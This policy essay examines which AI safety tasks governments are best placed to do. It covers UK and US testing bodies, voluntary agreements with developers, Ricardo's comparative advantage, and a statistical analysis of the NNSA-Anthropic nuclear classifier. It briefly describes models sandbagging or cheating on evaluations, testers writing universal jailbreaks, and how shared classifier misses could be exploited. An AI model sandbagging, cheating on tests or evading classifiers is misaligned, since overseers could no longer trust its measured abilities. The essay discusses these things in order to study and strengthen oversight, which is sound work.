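# Where governments hold a comparative advantage in frontier AI safety work

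## How governments came to test frontier AI models

Since late 2023, government bodies in the United Kingdom and the United States have tested many of the world's most capable AI models, often before their public release. The testers look mainly for abilities that bear on national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The companies that build the models run similar tests and know their own products better than officials do, so it is not obvious what government testing adds.

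A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains frontier models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its protections hold.

Those protections are usually called safeguards. They include training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, filters that screen questions and answers, and monitoring that identifies suspicious users. All of them can interfere with testing. Suppose testers put 100 questions about making a pathogen more dangerous to the version of a model that the public uses. The model refuses 80 of them and answers 15 of the other 20 correctly. The testers can't tell how many it would have got right if it had answered them all, because the number could be anywhere from 15 to 95.

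Developers therefore often give testers a copy of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that they can measure its full ability. The results matter even though ordinary customers don't get this copy, because users sometimes find ways around safeguards and a thief could steal the model. Users can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's consent. To learn how well the safeguards hold, testers attack the ordinary version.

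### The UK institute and the US centre

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute has evaluated frontier systems since then, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its director, Adam Beaumont (2025), described the change as a move to "a clearer, more focused remit" and reported that the staff had tested more than 30 models.

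The American body, which has had three names, grew out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The administration placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that has worked on measurement and standards for more than 120 years. NIST is not a regulator, and companies mostly deal with it by choice.

| Name | In use | Stated role |
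| --- | --- | --- |
| US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) | Until June 2025 | Advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Act as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Since autumn 2026 | The same, for commercial "SI systems" |

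In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced a change that altered the centre's mission and removed the word "safety" from its name. NIST (2025) presented the new centre as a place for companies to bring their models and their questions. NIST's current list of the centre's tasks, in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also omits the word "safety" and focuses on security instead. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten the country, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and checks adversaries' models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an outsider can trigger. Its staff must also represent US interests abroad against regulation that Washington considers burdensome. Defending American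 companies against foreign rules could conflict with testing their models.

The second change seems to be one of vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, the president signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The order takes its definition of Super Intelligence from the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, so the new term covers the same systems. The centre was still called CAISI in July. By 28 October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) called it CAISSI, probably because of the order. The first tasks that SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, listed for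 CAISI in 2025 reappear almost word for word in the current list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The British and American testers have kept working together throughout. In 2024, when both bodies still had "safety" in their names, they jointly tested an unreleased model. In July 2026 they examined the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026).

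### The voluntary agreements

Anyone can test an open-weight model by downloading it, and the US centre has done so with several Chinese ones. Most American frontier models are not open-weight. To test one before its release, a government needs the developer's cooperation, which governments have sought through voluntary agreements with companies.

The first two American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from 29 August 2024. They were memoranda of understanding, which generally create no legal duty. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to major new models before and after public release and work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

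After the change of administration, the centre renegotiated both agreements to bring them into line with Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, covers secrecy and safeguards in more detail than the 2024 announcement. The agreements support testing in classified environments, where only people with security clearance may work and testers can use secret government material. Developers "frequently" hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, though the announcement does not give the share.

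By that date the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. This figure is not directly comparable with the British figure of more than 30, which counts models, because one model can go through several evaluations.

Developers work with governments partly for their expertise and partly for the benefit to their own reputations. Microsoft wrote in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that combining government knowledge with its own experience of running AI systems would help it anticipate security risks and build public trust. Microsoft also works with the UK institute. The British government has memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, and all three memoranda include commitments to work with the institute. In late 2025 the institute also began a research partnership with Google DeepMind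 involving shared data and joint publications. Beaumont wrote that developers "continue to work with us" because the evaluations are rigorous and reproducible. This is a director's view of his own institute, but the word "continue" fits an arrangement that developers could end.

In June 2026, Meta was the last major US developer that had not agreed to submit its models for government review, and the Trump administration was pressing it to do so, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, which draws on a New York Times report. The administration presumably would not have needed to press Meta if it had a clear power to compel the review. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed that month, likewise "asks" companies to share powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

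### One evaluation from start to finish

Under an existing agreement, a developer gives government testers access to a model a few weeks before its planned release, often in a version with the safeguards turned off.

The testers choose tasks in a field that worries them. For hacking, they might give the model a practice network with known weaknesses and record how far into it the model gets. For biology, they might ask questions that only a specialist could answer. They might also have one group of people attempt a piece of laboratory work with the model's help and another attempt it with ordinary internet searches, then compare the results. The difference is the model's uplift, meaning how much it improves a person's performance at a harmful task. Uplift is hard to measure well, and NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating it.

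Testers have to check a score before anyone relies on it. A model may score too high by cheating, for instance by finding the answer to a hacking exercise online instead of hacking. It may also score too low by sandbagging, which means doing worse than it could because it is being tested. The UK institute has experimented with methods for detecting sandbagging. Its researchers also study transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, because a pass or fail result can hide either problem.

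The testers then try to write jailbreaks for the version with its safeguards on. Jailbreaks are prompts or procedures that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Universal jailbreaks are the most useful to an attacker because they work on many different requests. Beaumont reported that when the UK institute worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test the companies' biological safeguards, they found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

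The testers then tell the developer what they found, and the developer can try to fix any weakness in the safeguards before release. OpenAI has described this step publicly. The company let the American and British testers study ChatGPT's abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, and later extended the work to its AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The work with NIST uncovered two new vulnerabilities, according to a summary of OpenAI's account by the news site CyberScoop.

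The developer decides how to respond to the test results. NIST wrote of "potential safety improvements" in its 2024 announcement and "voluntary product improvements" in its 2026 one, and mentioned no power to delay a release in either. The results also show the government what a model can do before criminals or foreign states have had time to try it.

### TRAINS and the national laboratories

NIST's staff specialise in measurement and do not design nuclear weapons or track foreign hackers. The centre is assigned to lead only unclassified evaluations, although its agreements with developers also allow for classified ones. For much of the work outside its expertise or remit, it relies on other agencies through a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security).

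The US institute formed TRAINS in November 2024 and took the chair. The founding members, which NIST named in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, came from four departments besides Commerce:

- the Department of Defense, including its digital and AI office and the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign communications and protects the government's own
- ten national laboratories, along with the department that funds them, Energy
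- the Department of Homeland Security and its cyber defence agency, CISA, which helps to protect power grids, hospitals and the like against attack
- the National Institutes of Health, the medical research agency of the Department of Health and Human Services.

These agencies lend the taskforce their experts and equipment. Together they develop new tests, assess risks, and attack models to find their weaknesses. Their work covers nuclear and radiological security, biology, chemistry, hacking and conventional military uses. Evaluators from any part of government may join the centre's tests of a developer's model, and they give feedback through TRAINS. The headline on the founding announcement gave the number of bodies as six, with the National Security Agency counted separately from its parent department. In May 2026 NIST said the taskforce had more than ten member agencies but did not name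 the new ones.

The national laboratories are 17 large research institutes that the Department of Energy funds and oversees. Most companies have nothing quite like them. A university, a company or a non-profit body runs all but one of the laboratories under contract, so most of the scientists are not civil servants. Several laboratories began in the wartime project that built the first atomic bomb. Three, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, still design and maintain American nuclear weapons, while others work on physics, energy or biology. The laboratories also have some of the fastest computers in the world. When Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, a programme to speed up science with AI, he told the energy secretary to use the laboratories to bring together researchers, supercomputers and scientific data, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump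 Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025).

Much of the testing does not need a place like that. In October 2026 Scale AI, a private company, published DualChem, a standard set of tests that it produced through a partnership with the US centre. FedScoop reported that the aim was to help government agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry. The company supplied the test, and the government was the customer. Developers can also run hacking exercises and hire biologists. A public body with a limited staff, and perhaps a few weeks with each new model, has to choose which parts of safety work to do itself.

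## What comparative advantage means, and the case for a division of labour

Long before AI, economists asked a similar question about what a country should produce if its neighbour is better at producing everything. They answered that it should specialise in the goods it gives up less than its neighbour to produce, even though the neighbour is better at producing them.

A party has an absolute advantage in a task if it produces more than another party with the same effort. It has a comparative advantage if it gives up less valuable work elsewhere to do the task than the other party would, even if the other party does the task better. It holds an exclusive position if law or circumstance prevents anyone else from doing the task.

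The English economist David Ricardo worked out the theory of comparative advantage in 1817, in a chapter called *On Foreign Trade*. He supposed that England needed 100 workers for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth and 120 to make a certain quantity of wine, while Portugal needed 90 for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. Portugal has the absolute advantage in both because it needs fewer workers for each, but both countries gain if they exchange English cloth for Portuguese wine in those quantities. Portugal uses 80 workers to make the wine and gets cloth that would have taken it 90. England uses 100 workers to make the cloth and gets wine that would have taken it 120.

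This comparison doesn't apply when only one party can do the work, because the other has no cost to compare. England could make wine if it had to, but a company with no access to state secrets can't build a test from them, however many people it assigns to the job.

Policy writing often blurs these ideas. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, says that "only the federal government can and should" do three things: comprehensively assess AI systems for abilities relevant to national security, evaluate foreign AI, and coordinate classified threat assessments across agencies. Only the federal government can coordinate the classified assessments, but outsiders can also evaluate foreign AI, since they can test open-weight Chinese models. Companies already do much of the work of assessing models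 for dangerous abilities, as Scale AI did with its chemistry tests, though a fully comprehensive assessment may still need secrets that only officials hold.

A government should be the first to take up work in which it has a comparative advantage. If it falls behind, others can step in, which would be impossible if only the government could do the work.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer and a government each have one team, and safety needs two kinds of work. Alignment experiments test ways to make an AI system do what its makers intend, and threat assessments describe who might misuse a model and how. In one month, the developer's team can run 10 experiments or write 2 assessments, while the government's team can run 1 experiment or write 1 assessment.

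The developer is better at both jobs, but its team could run 5 experiments in the half month it takes to write an assessment. The government takes twice as long to write one, but could run only 1 experiment in that time. The government therefore has the comparative advantage in assessments.

| How the teams spend ten months each | Experiments | Assessments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed: developer 8 months on experiments and 2 on assessments, government 5 and 5 | 80 + 5 = 85 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
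| Specialised: developer on experiments only, government on assessments only | 100 | 10 |

Specialising yields 15 more experiments and one more assessment from the same people.

Comparative advantage determines which side should be asked to do a job first, but the other side may still have to do some of it. If safety required 12 assessments, the government's team could write only 10 in the time available. The developer would have to spend a month writing the other 2, and the totals would be 90 experiments and 12 assessments.

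The gain also depends on the government being further behind in one job than in the other. If its team could run 5 experiments a month instead of 1, it would be half as fast as the developer at both jobs. Each side would then give up 5 experiments for every assessment it did, and dividing the work would gain nothing. So the fact that governments lag behind developers is not by itself a reason to specialise.

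The case for specialising assumes that the two sides share what they produce. If they don't, then after ten months the developer has 100 experiments but no assessment of who is likely to attack its model, so it may guard against the wrong people. The government has 10 assessments but no experimental results, so it knows who the attackers are but can't tell whether the methods for controlling a model work. Under the mixed allocation, the developer would at least have had 80 experiments and 4 assessments, and the government 5 of each. Ricardo saw the same risk for Portugal, which without trade would have to make its own cloth, "probably inferior in quality as well as quantity".

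Secrecy can prevent the exchange even when both sides want it. An assessment that draws on secret intelligence is of little use to engineers who are not allowed to read it. The United States grants security clearances almost entirely to its own citizens, and the America First Policy Institute describes the staff of AI developers as mostly foreign nationals.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for a division of labour between governments and developers runs as follows:

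1. Governments trail developers in staff, computing and knowledge of the models.
2. Governments hold assets that developers can't buy: secrets, intelligence, neutrality among rivals, legal authority and responsibility for the public.
3. Work that rests on these assets matters for safety.
4. Governments should therefore concentrate on that work.

The US government lags in staffing. The America First Policy Institute put the highest federal salary for non-executive posts in 2025 at $195,200, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earned over $500,000. It counted 20 to 30 full-time employees at the US centre. In November 2026 the Associated Press still called the centre "tiny" and said it had no permanent leader (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Most of the expertise needed in a national security crisis over AI is outside government, according to the Institute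 for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025).

The British government has done better at hiring. The UK institute has over 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It attributes this to an unusual structure that lets it operate like a start-up inside government.

The evidence on government computing is also mixed. In 2025 US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips for classified work. The America First Policy Institute reported that the command's chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with that much computing on classified networks. Commercial data centres at the time held tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips. But governments can buy computing when they decide to. The same institute described Solstice, a data centre that the Energy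 Department was planning with Nvidia and Oracle, with capacity to match about 100,000 H100s.

Money is less help to governments in gaining knowledge of the models. A developer has watched its model through months of training before an official sees it, and some models never reach officials. Rosen and Covino pointed out in *After Mythos* that the existing American agreements seem to cover only models that companies intend to release, and a company's most powerful model may be one that it keeps for its own use. Developers' greater knowledge of their models looks like the most secure part of the first premise.

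Only some of the assets in the second premise are exclusive to governments. Secrets are the clearest case. The Center for European Policy Analysis's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* gives access to national security information as the reason government institutes can add something to companies' own tests. The UK institute likewise claims a "unique capability" for state-backed evaluators to use such information. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues are more precise in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* They note that some people in private industry hold clearances, but that large-scale work with classified material is difficult for companies, and impossible with the most sensitive material. They also warn against overestimating how often a test needs such material. Much of the work on biological risks doesn't need it. Intelligence on hostile states and criminals is less exclusive than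 nuclear secrets, since developers can see what their own users type.

Governments also have the advantage of neutrality, because they have no product to sell, whereas a developer that tests its own model has an interest in the result. Thurnherr and colleagues observed that outside evaluators may have one too if they depend on contracts from the companies they assess. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* argued for public testing on the related ground that companies rushing to build more capable systems can skimp on protection.

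But no law guarantees a government's neutrality, and recent events have put the US centre's neutrality in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report in The Information, described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House in October. In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). ABC News added that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which makes its judgements harder for outsiders to check. These reports don't show that the White House has favoured one developer over another, but they give a company worried about its standing with the president some reason to worry about its test results.

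Only governments have legal authority, but the American and British governments have so far relied mostly on requests, so that authority can't explain much of what their testers do now.

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues for a government role mainly on the basis of the government's responsibility for the public. Early in 2025, when the US institute's survival was uncertain, Ball argued in *On the US AI Safety Institute* that measuring AI risks of catastrophic harm is "obviously a government function". There would be little point in having a government, Ball wrote, if it didn't assess and reduce dangers such as engineered disease and large-scale cyberattacks. This argument is about duty, not about who can do the work at the lowest cost. It shows that officials must make sure somebody competent does the assessments, but they could still delegate the work, just as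 a government responsible for bridges can hire a firm to inspect them.

Few people would deny the third premise. If a model could help someone build a weapon, and only officials know enough to find out, the test is worth running. In *Beyond Corporate Promises*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology therefore urged the US centre and the national laboratories to keep using classified datasets in their tests for chemical and biological risks.

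An advantage in this work is a reason for governments to concentrate on it only if the work also matters more than whatever they would do otherwise. People who think the largest danger is a model that acts on its own, outside human control, have less reason to believe that it does, because weapons secrets and intelligence on terrorists contribute little to keeping such a model in check. The UK institute's alignment team stated in its published research agenda that no known technical method is reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across the full range of mental work). If that is right, an additional alignment researcher in government may be worth more than an additional threat analyst, even if a developer would get more out of the same researcher.

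Thurnherr and colleagues suggest deciding separately for each safety test who should develop it. They would first list the parties with the expertise, secrets, money and access to models that the test needs. They would then ask which of them would be fastest, which is independent enough given the size of the risk, and whether a public body could tell if the test didn't work. In their worked examples, the only kind of test kept wholly inside government uses deep access to a model to examine whether it can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. For less sensitive tests, including some on hacking, they would have public bodies fund outside groups and perhaps oblige developers to build tests that others can verify. This supports a narrow role for governments in building tests and a much wider one in funding and checking them.

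### The case for broad ability

Even supporters of a distinct government role want governments to do some work that others could do. The America First Policy Institute also wants the US centre to give other agencies hands-on technical help, forecast the course of AI and write standards. It wants the centre to help American industry "win the AI race" too, which fits badly with testing that industry's products. Some of the proposed work has nothing to do with state secrets. Ball, for example, hoped that the institute would in time help create tests for ordinary uses of AI, such as whether a system can reliably update a hospital's health records.

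Others go further and want governments to do general safety research themselves. Rosen and Covino proposed that the US Energy Department buy computing and negotiate access to frontier models for government-run research in secure facilities. They would also have the US centre test for loss of control and the automation of AI research. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for an enlarged centre, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, includes research on reliability and security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers the largest government role of these, a project to build artificial general intelligence. It describes what such a project would need, including its own alignment teams, but does not recommend starting one.

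The UK institute is the best evidence that a government can work this broadly. In *Our Research Agenda*, it calls itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. Its research areas include hacking, safeguards, alignment, the control of models that don't behave as intended, and AI's influence on people's opinions. Beaumont reported a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, published in *Science*, and a large study with Anthropic of how small amounts of corrupted data can affect a model's training. Governments, companies and academics around the world use the institute's free testing software. Hardly any of this work requires access to secret information.

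These results show that a public body can hire good researchers and produce work that others use. They don't show that Britain gets more safety this way than it would by specialising, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved on threat assessments. The institute's alignment work is also less of a counterexample than it first appears, because it too involves a division of labour, in which the government chooses the problems and brings the researchers together. The institute's researchers break large problems into smaller ones that specialists in established fields, such as theoretical computer science, can work on, and it pays others to solve many of them. It explained in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that it wanted to draw on the combined effort of academia and industry, and it set up a fund with grants of up to £200,000 for academics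 and non-profit bodies. It also leads an alignment research project with its Canadian counterpart, Amazon and Anthropic, which the UK government announced in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

### Can governments build the advantages they lack?

The invented example uses fixed numbers, but real abilities change, as Ricardo recognised. *On Foreign Trade* explains that if England discovered a better way to make wine, it would stop importing wine and make its own. If the improvement were large enough, the two countries might even swap industries.

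Governments can improve in the same way. Thurnherr and colleagues noted that public bodies with enough resources can build expertise over time, and the UK institute built its technical staff from nothing in a few years. Much of the difference between Britain and the United States comes from spending. The America First Policy Institute compared the $30 million that the US centre had received since its founding with more than $330 million committed to the British one. A government that specialises because it is weak in general research today may therefore make that weakness permanent, since it will have no experienced staff to build on.

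Ricardo's theory also assumes that people and capital don't move easily between the two countries, which fits AI badly. If they did, Ricardo wrote, English investors would gain by making both the wine and the cloth in Portugal. AI researchers do move between companies and governments, and computing can too. Higher pay draws researchers to the companies, but some have gone the other way to join the UK institute. A government that lags behind companies in staff can therefore partly catch up, at a cost.

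Governments keep an advantage longer when it rests on something developers can't acquire. A developer can hire a former intelligence officer, but it can't acquire the agency's sources or give itself the right to hold weapons designs. This is a reason for governments to prioritise work that only they can do, but it isn't a reason to stop building other abilities, especially those they expect to need for many years.

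### Can a specialised government judge what it hears?

The objection that most limits the argument is that a government must still decide whether to believe developers' results, even if it leaves general research to them. It has to recognise when a model has cheated on a test or hidden what it can do. Thurnherr and colleagues pointed out that interpreting a result may require detailed knowledge of how the test was built. The skills needed to judge results therefore overlap with those needed to build tests.

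In *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), Scale AI suggested a three-way split in which outside evaluators build and run the tests, developers supply the models, and government agencies contribute expert knowledge and interpret the findings. Scale AI sells this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the arrangement. It also argued, with some justification, that the US government relies too much on developers to assess their own systems. But under its plan, officials would interpret tests they had neither built nor run. Unless they had done similar work before, they would depend on the evaluator much as they now depend on the developer.

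Work that only a government can do can be hard for outsiders to check. Executive Order 14409 sets up classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu objected in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that this leaves no outside party with the technical knowledge to catch mistakes. Developers may be unable to see the agency's errors, and the government's other testers may be too inexperienced to look for them.

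In the invented example, suppose that a government team that never runs experiments loses touch with the technology, and half of its assessments become useless. Full specialisation then produces 100 experiments and 5 good assessments, compared with 85 and 9 under the mixed allocation. Now suppose that spending one month in every ten on experiments is enough to keep the team's skills up. The team runs 1 experiment and writes 9 good assessments, while the developer still runs 100 experiments. Together they produce 101 experiments and 9 good assessments, which is 16 more experiments than under the mixed allocation and the same number of good assessments.

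The government's single experiment adds almost nothing to the total, and the developer could have run it in three days. It is worth a month of the team's time because it keeps the other nine months' work sound. On these figures, a government should specialise but still do some research that developers clearly do better. The share of one month in ten is invented. The real share probably differs between fields, and it should be larger where nobody outside government can check the work.

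## Nuclear weapons knowledge: tests that only a government can run

Testing AI models for knowledge of nuclear weapons design is the clearest case of AI safety work that only a government can do, because American law controls who may know the correct answers.

### Secret from its creation

In the United States, nuclear weapons information can be secret without an official deciding to classify it. Most other American secrets are information that the government owns or controls and that an official has chosen to classify. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material that goes into them, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except for what the government has since released. Most of what civilian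 reactor engineers need has been released. Lawyers call the data that remains restricted "born secret" because it is secret from the moment somebody works it out. The definition makes no exception for people who have never worked for the government.

It is unclear how far the courts would enforce this against a private person. In 1979 the government won a court order that stopped *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although its author claimed to have relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeal court ruled on whether the restriction was constitutional. A developer that wants government contracts has more reason to be cautious than a magazine does.

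These rules hinder every stage of testing. A full test needs questions about the steps where an amateur would go wrong, but people without access may not know which steps those are and can write questions only from published material. The test also needs correct answers to compare with the model's. If the model gets a secret detail right, its reply is Restricted Data on an ordinary company computer. An expert who tells the developer that the reply is right gives away the secret. The Energy Department therefore forbids people with clearances to confirm or deny weapons information that appears in public. Hiring a retired weapons designer doesn't solve the problem, because the duty of secrecy continues after retirement.

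The government can let others do the work, as it does with the contractors that run its laboratories, but it chooses who they are, where they work and what they may tell others.

Developers usually publish a system card describing the tests they ran on a new model. In its January 2025 card for o3-mini, OpenAI reported that it had tested nuclear knowledge using only unclassified material, which limited its ability to assess particular steps in developing a weapon. It said a comprehensive assessment would require collaboration with the Energy Department.

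### From secret tests to a shared classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, maintains American nuclear warheads and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It also leads the US government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to *AI*, a department web page about its national security work. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

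The best-documented example of this testing is the NNSA's work with Anthropic. Anthropic dates the formal partnership from February 2024. That April, NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, acting as attackers to try to get dangerous help from the model. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed no frontier model had been in one before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Because the computers and the people reading the answers were already cleared for classified information, the model could give a correct answer without anyone breaking the law.

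Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation," and the law supports that claim.

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a defence. The agency gave the company a list of indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon and not about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic explained that the agency had written the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to read it. This let engineers use what the agency knew without seeing the secrets themselves. The agency may have had to leave out some of its best indicators, because one precise enough to catch an expert could itself reveal what the expert was looking for.

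Anthropic's staff then used the list to build an AI classifier that labels ongoing conversations as concerning or harmless, much as a spam filter sorts email.

The NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more, some concerning and some harmless. The total was more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the labels the prompts should have had. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two repeated the cycle.

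Only part of this work needed a government. The NNSA had to do the red-teaming, choose the indicators and confirm the labels. Any competent AI company could have built the classifier from those indicators, but only Anthropic could run it on users' conversations with Claude.

### What about 300 prompts can prove

In 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had detected 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. The company did not publish the underlying counts, but the percentages nearly determine them.

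Since there were no false alarms, every error was a weapons prompt that the classifier missed. These misses made up 5.2% of the weapons prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of all prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) were weapons prompts. Of the slightly more than 300 prompts, about 80 were therefore harmless. The published figures fit about 12 misses among 230 weapons prompts.

The overall figure of 96.2% is not very informative by itself, because it depends on the mix of prompts. A classifier that flagged everything would have scored 73%. The detection rate is more informative. With a sample of 230, it has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate for prompts of this kind is probably between 91% and 98%.

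The absence of false alarms is much weaker evidence than it looks. A classifier that makes occasional mistakes can easily get through 80 harmless prompts without one:

| True false-alarm rate | Chance of no false alarms in 80 harmless prompts | False alarms per million harmless conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 92% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 45% | 10,000 |
| 2% | 20% | 20,000 |
| 4% | 4% | 40,000 |

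Statisticians commonly reject a rate if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. By that standard, the test rules out false-alarm rates above about 4% and is compatible with anything lower.

The range matters because harmless conversations far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose a million harmless conversations about nuclear topics pass through the classifier, along with ten from people who want to build a weapon. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, reviewers would receive about 10,000 harmless conversations and nine or ten dangerous ones. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

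All of these calculations assume that the test prompts resemble real conversations, and Anthropic acknowledged that they did so only in part. The synthetic prompts were clearly one kind or the other, whereas real users often write things that fall in between. Anthropic also didn't specify whether the final figures come from prompts that had already guided its repeated adjustments to the classifier. If they do, the classifier would probably do worse on new prompts.

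By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experiment. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was switched on. This was a fairer test than the synthetic one because the red-teamers hadn't written their prompts with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic, so the experiment shows that the classifier can work in practice but not how often it fails.

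The classifier's misses are harder to judge. Someone trying to design a weapon would need to ask many questions, which gives the classifier many chances to flag one. That helps only if the misses are random. If they share some feature, such as a particular way of phrasing a request, a patient user could learn to exploit it.

### Newer models and other developers

The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 spends many pages on biology, with a description, a threshold and a score for most tests, but covers radiological and nuclear risk in one paragraph. In that paragraph, Anthropic says it runs no nuclear evaluations of its own and doesn't publish the NNSA's results. The agency gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance" rather than full results, so the company has to decide whether to release a model based on a summary it can't check.

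Anthropic used to treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one group. The weapons thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which set out what a model must be able to do before stronger protections become due, now name only chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), knowledge can speed up work on these weapons far more than work on nuclear and radiological weapons, where the main obstacle is getting the materials. The company added that it was still working closely with the Energy Department on nuclear risks.

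A month later that work looked less secure, because the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic over a dispute between the company and the government (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). In June, Anthropic summarised the risks of Claude Mythos 5 under two headings, one for autonomy and one for chemical and biological weapons. The summary doesn't show whether the NNSA examined the model. The lack of a nuclear heading doesn't show that nuclear testing had stopped, since the company had never published the results.

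Even less is public about other developers. The Department of Energy doesn't name the companies whose models the NNSA tests. There are reasons to think Anthropic isn't the only one. The US centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow for classified testing, and the TRAINS taskforce covers nuclear and radiological security. But the agreements don't prove that anyone has run such tests.

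In 2025 Anthropic announced that it would share its classifier approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, as a blueprint for others. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that other developers could easily adopt the tool. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026), published in January, is more tentative. It mentions classifiers as one possible safeguard and describes "substantial uncertainty" about what further measures the field needs and which industry should take them.

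If the NNSA tests only some developers' models, the benefit is limited, because a person looking for help with a weapon can choose whichever model helps most. Once the agency's list of indicators exists, sharing it with another company takes very little effort, so there is a good case for offering it to all developers.

### Is design knowledge still worth guarding?

The basic physics of nuclear weapons is about eighty years old, and much of it is in textbooks. In the 1960s Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, asked a few young physicists with no access to weapons secrets to design a bomb, to test how far public knowledge could take a beginner. In about three years they produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. Since they could do this with public information, a model that only repeats such information seems to add little.

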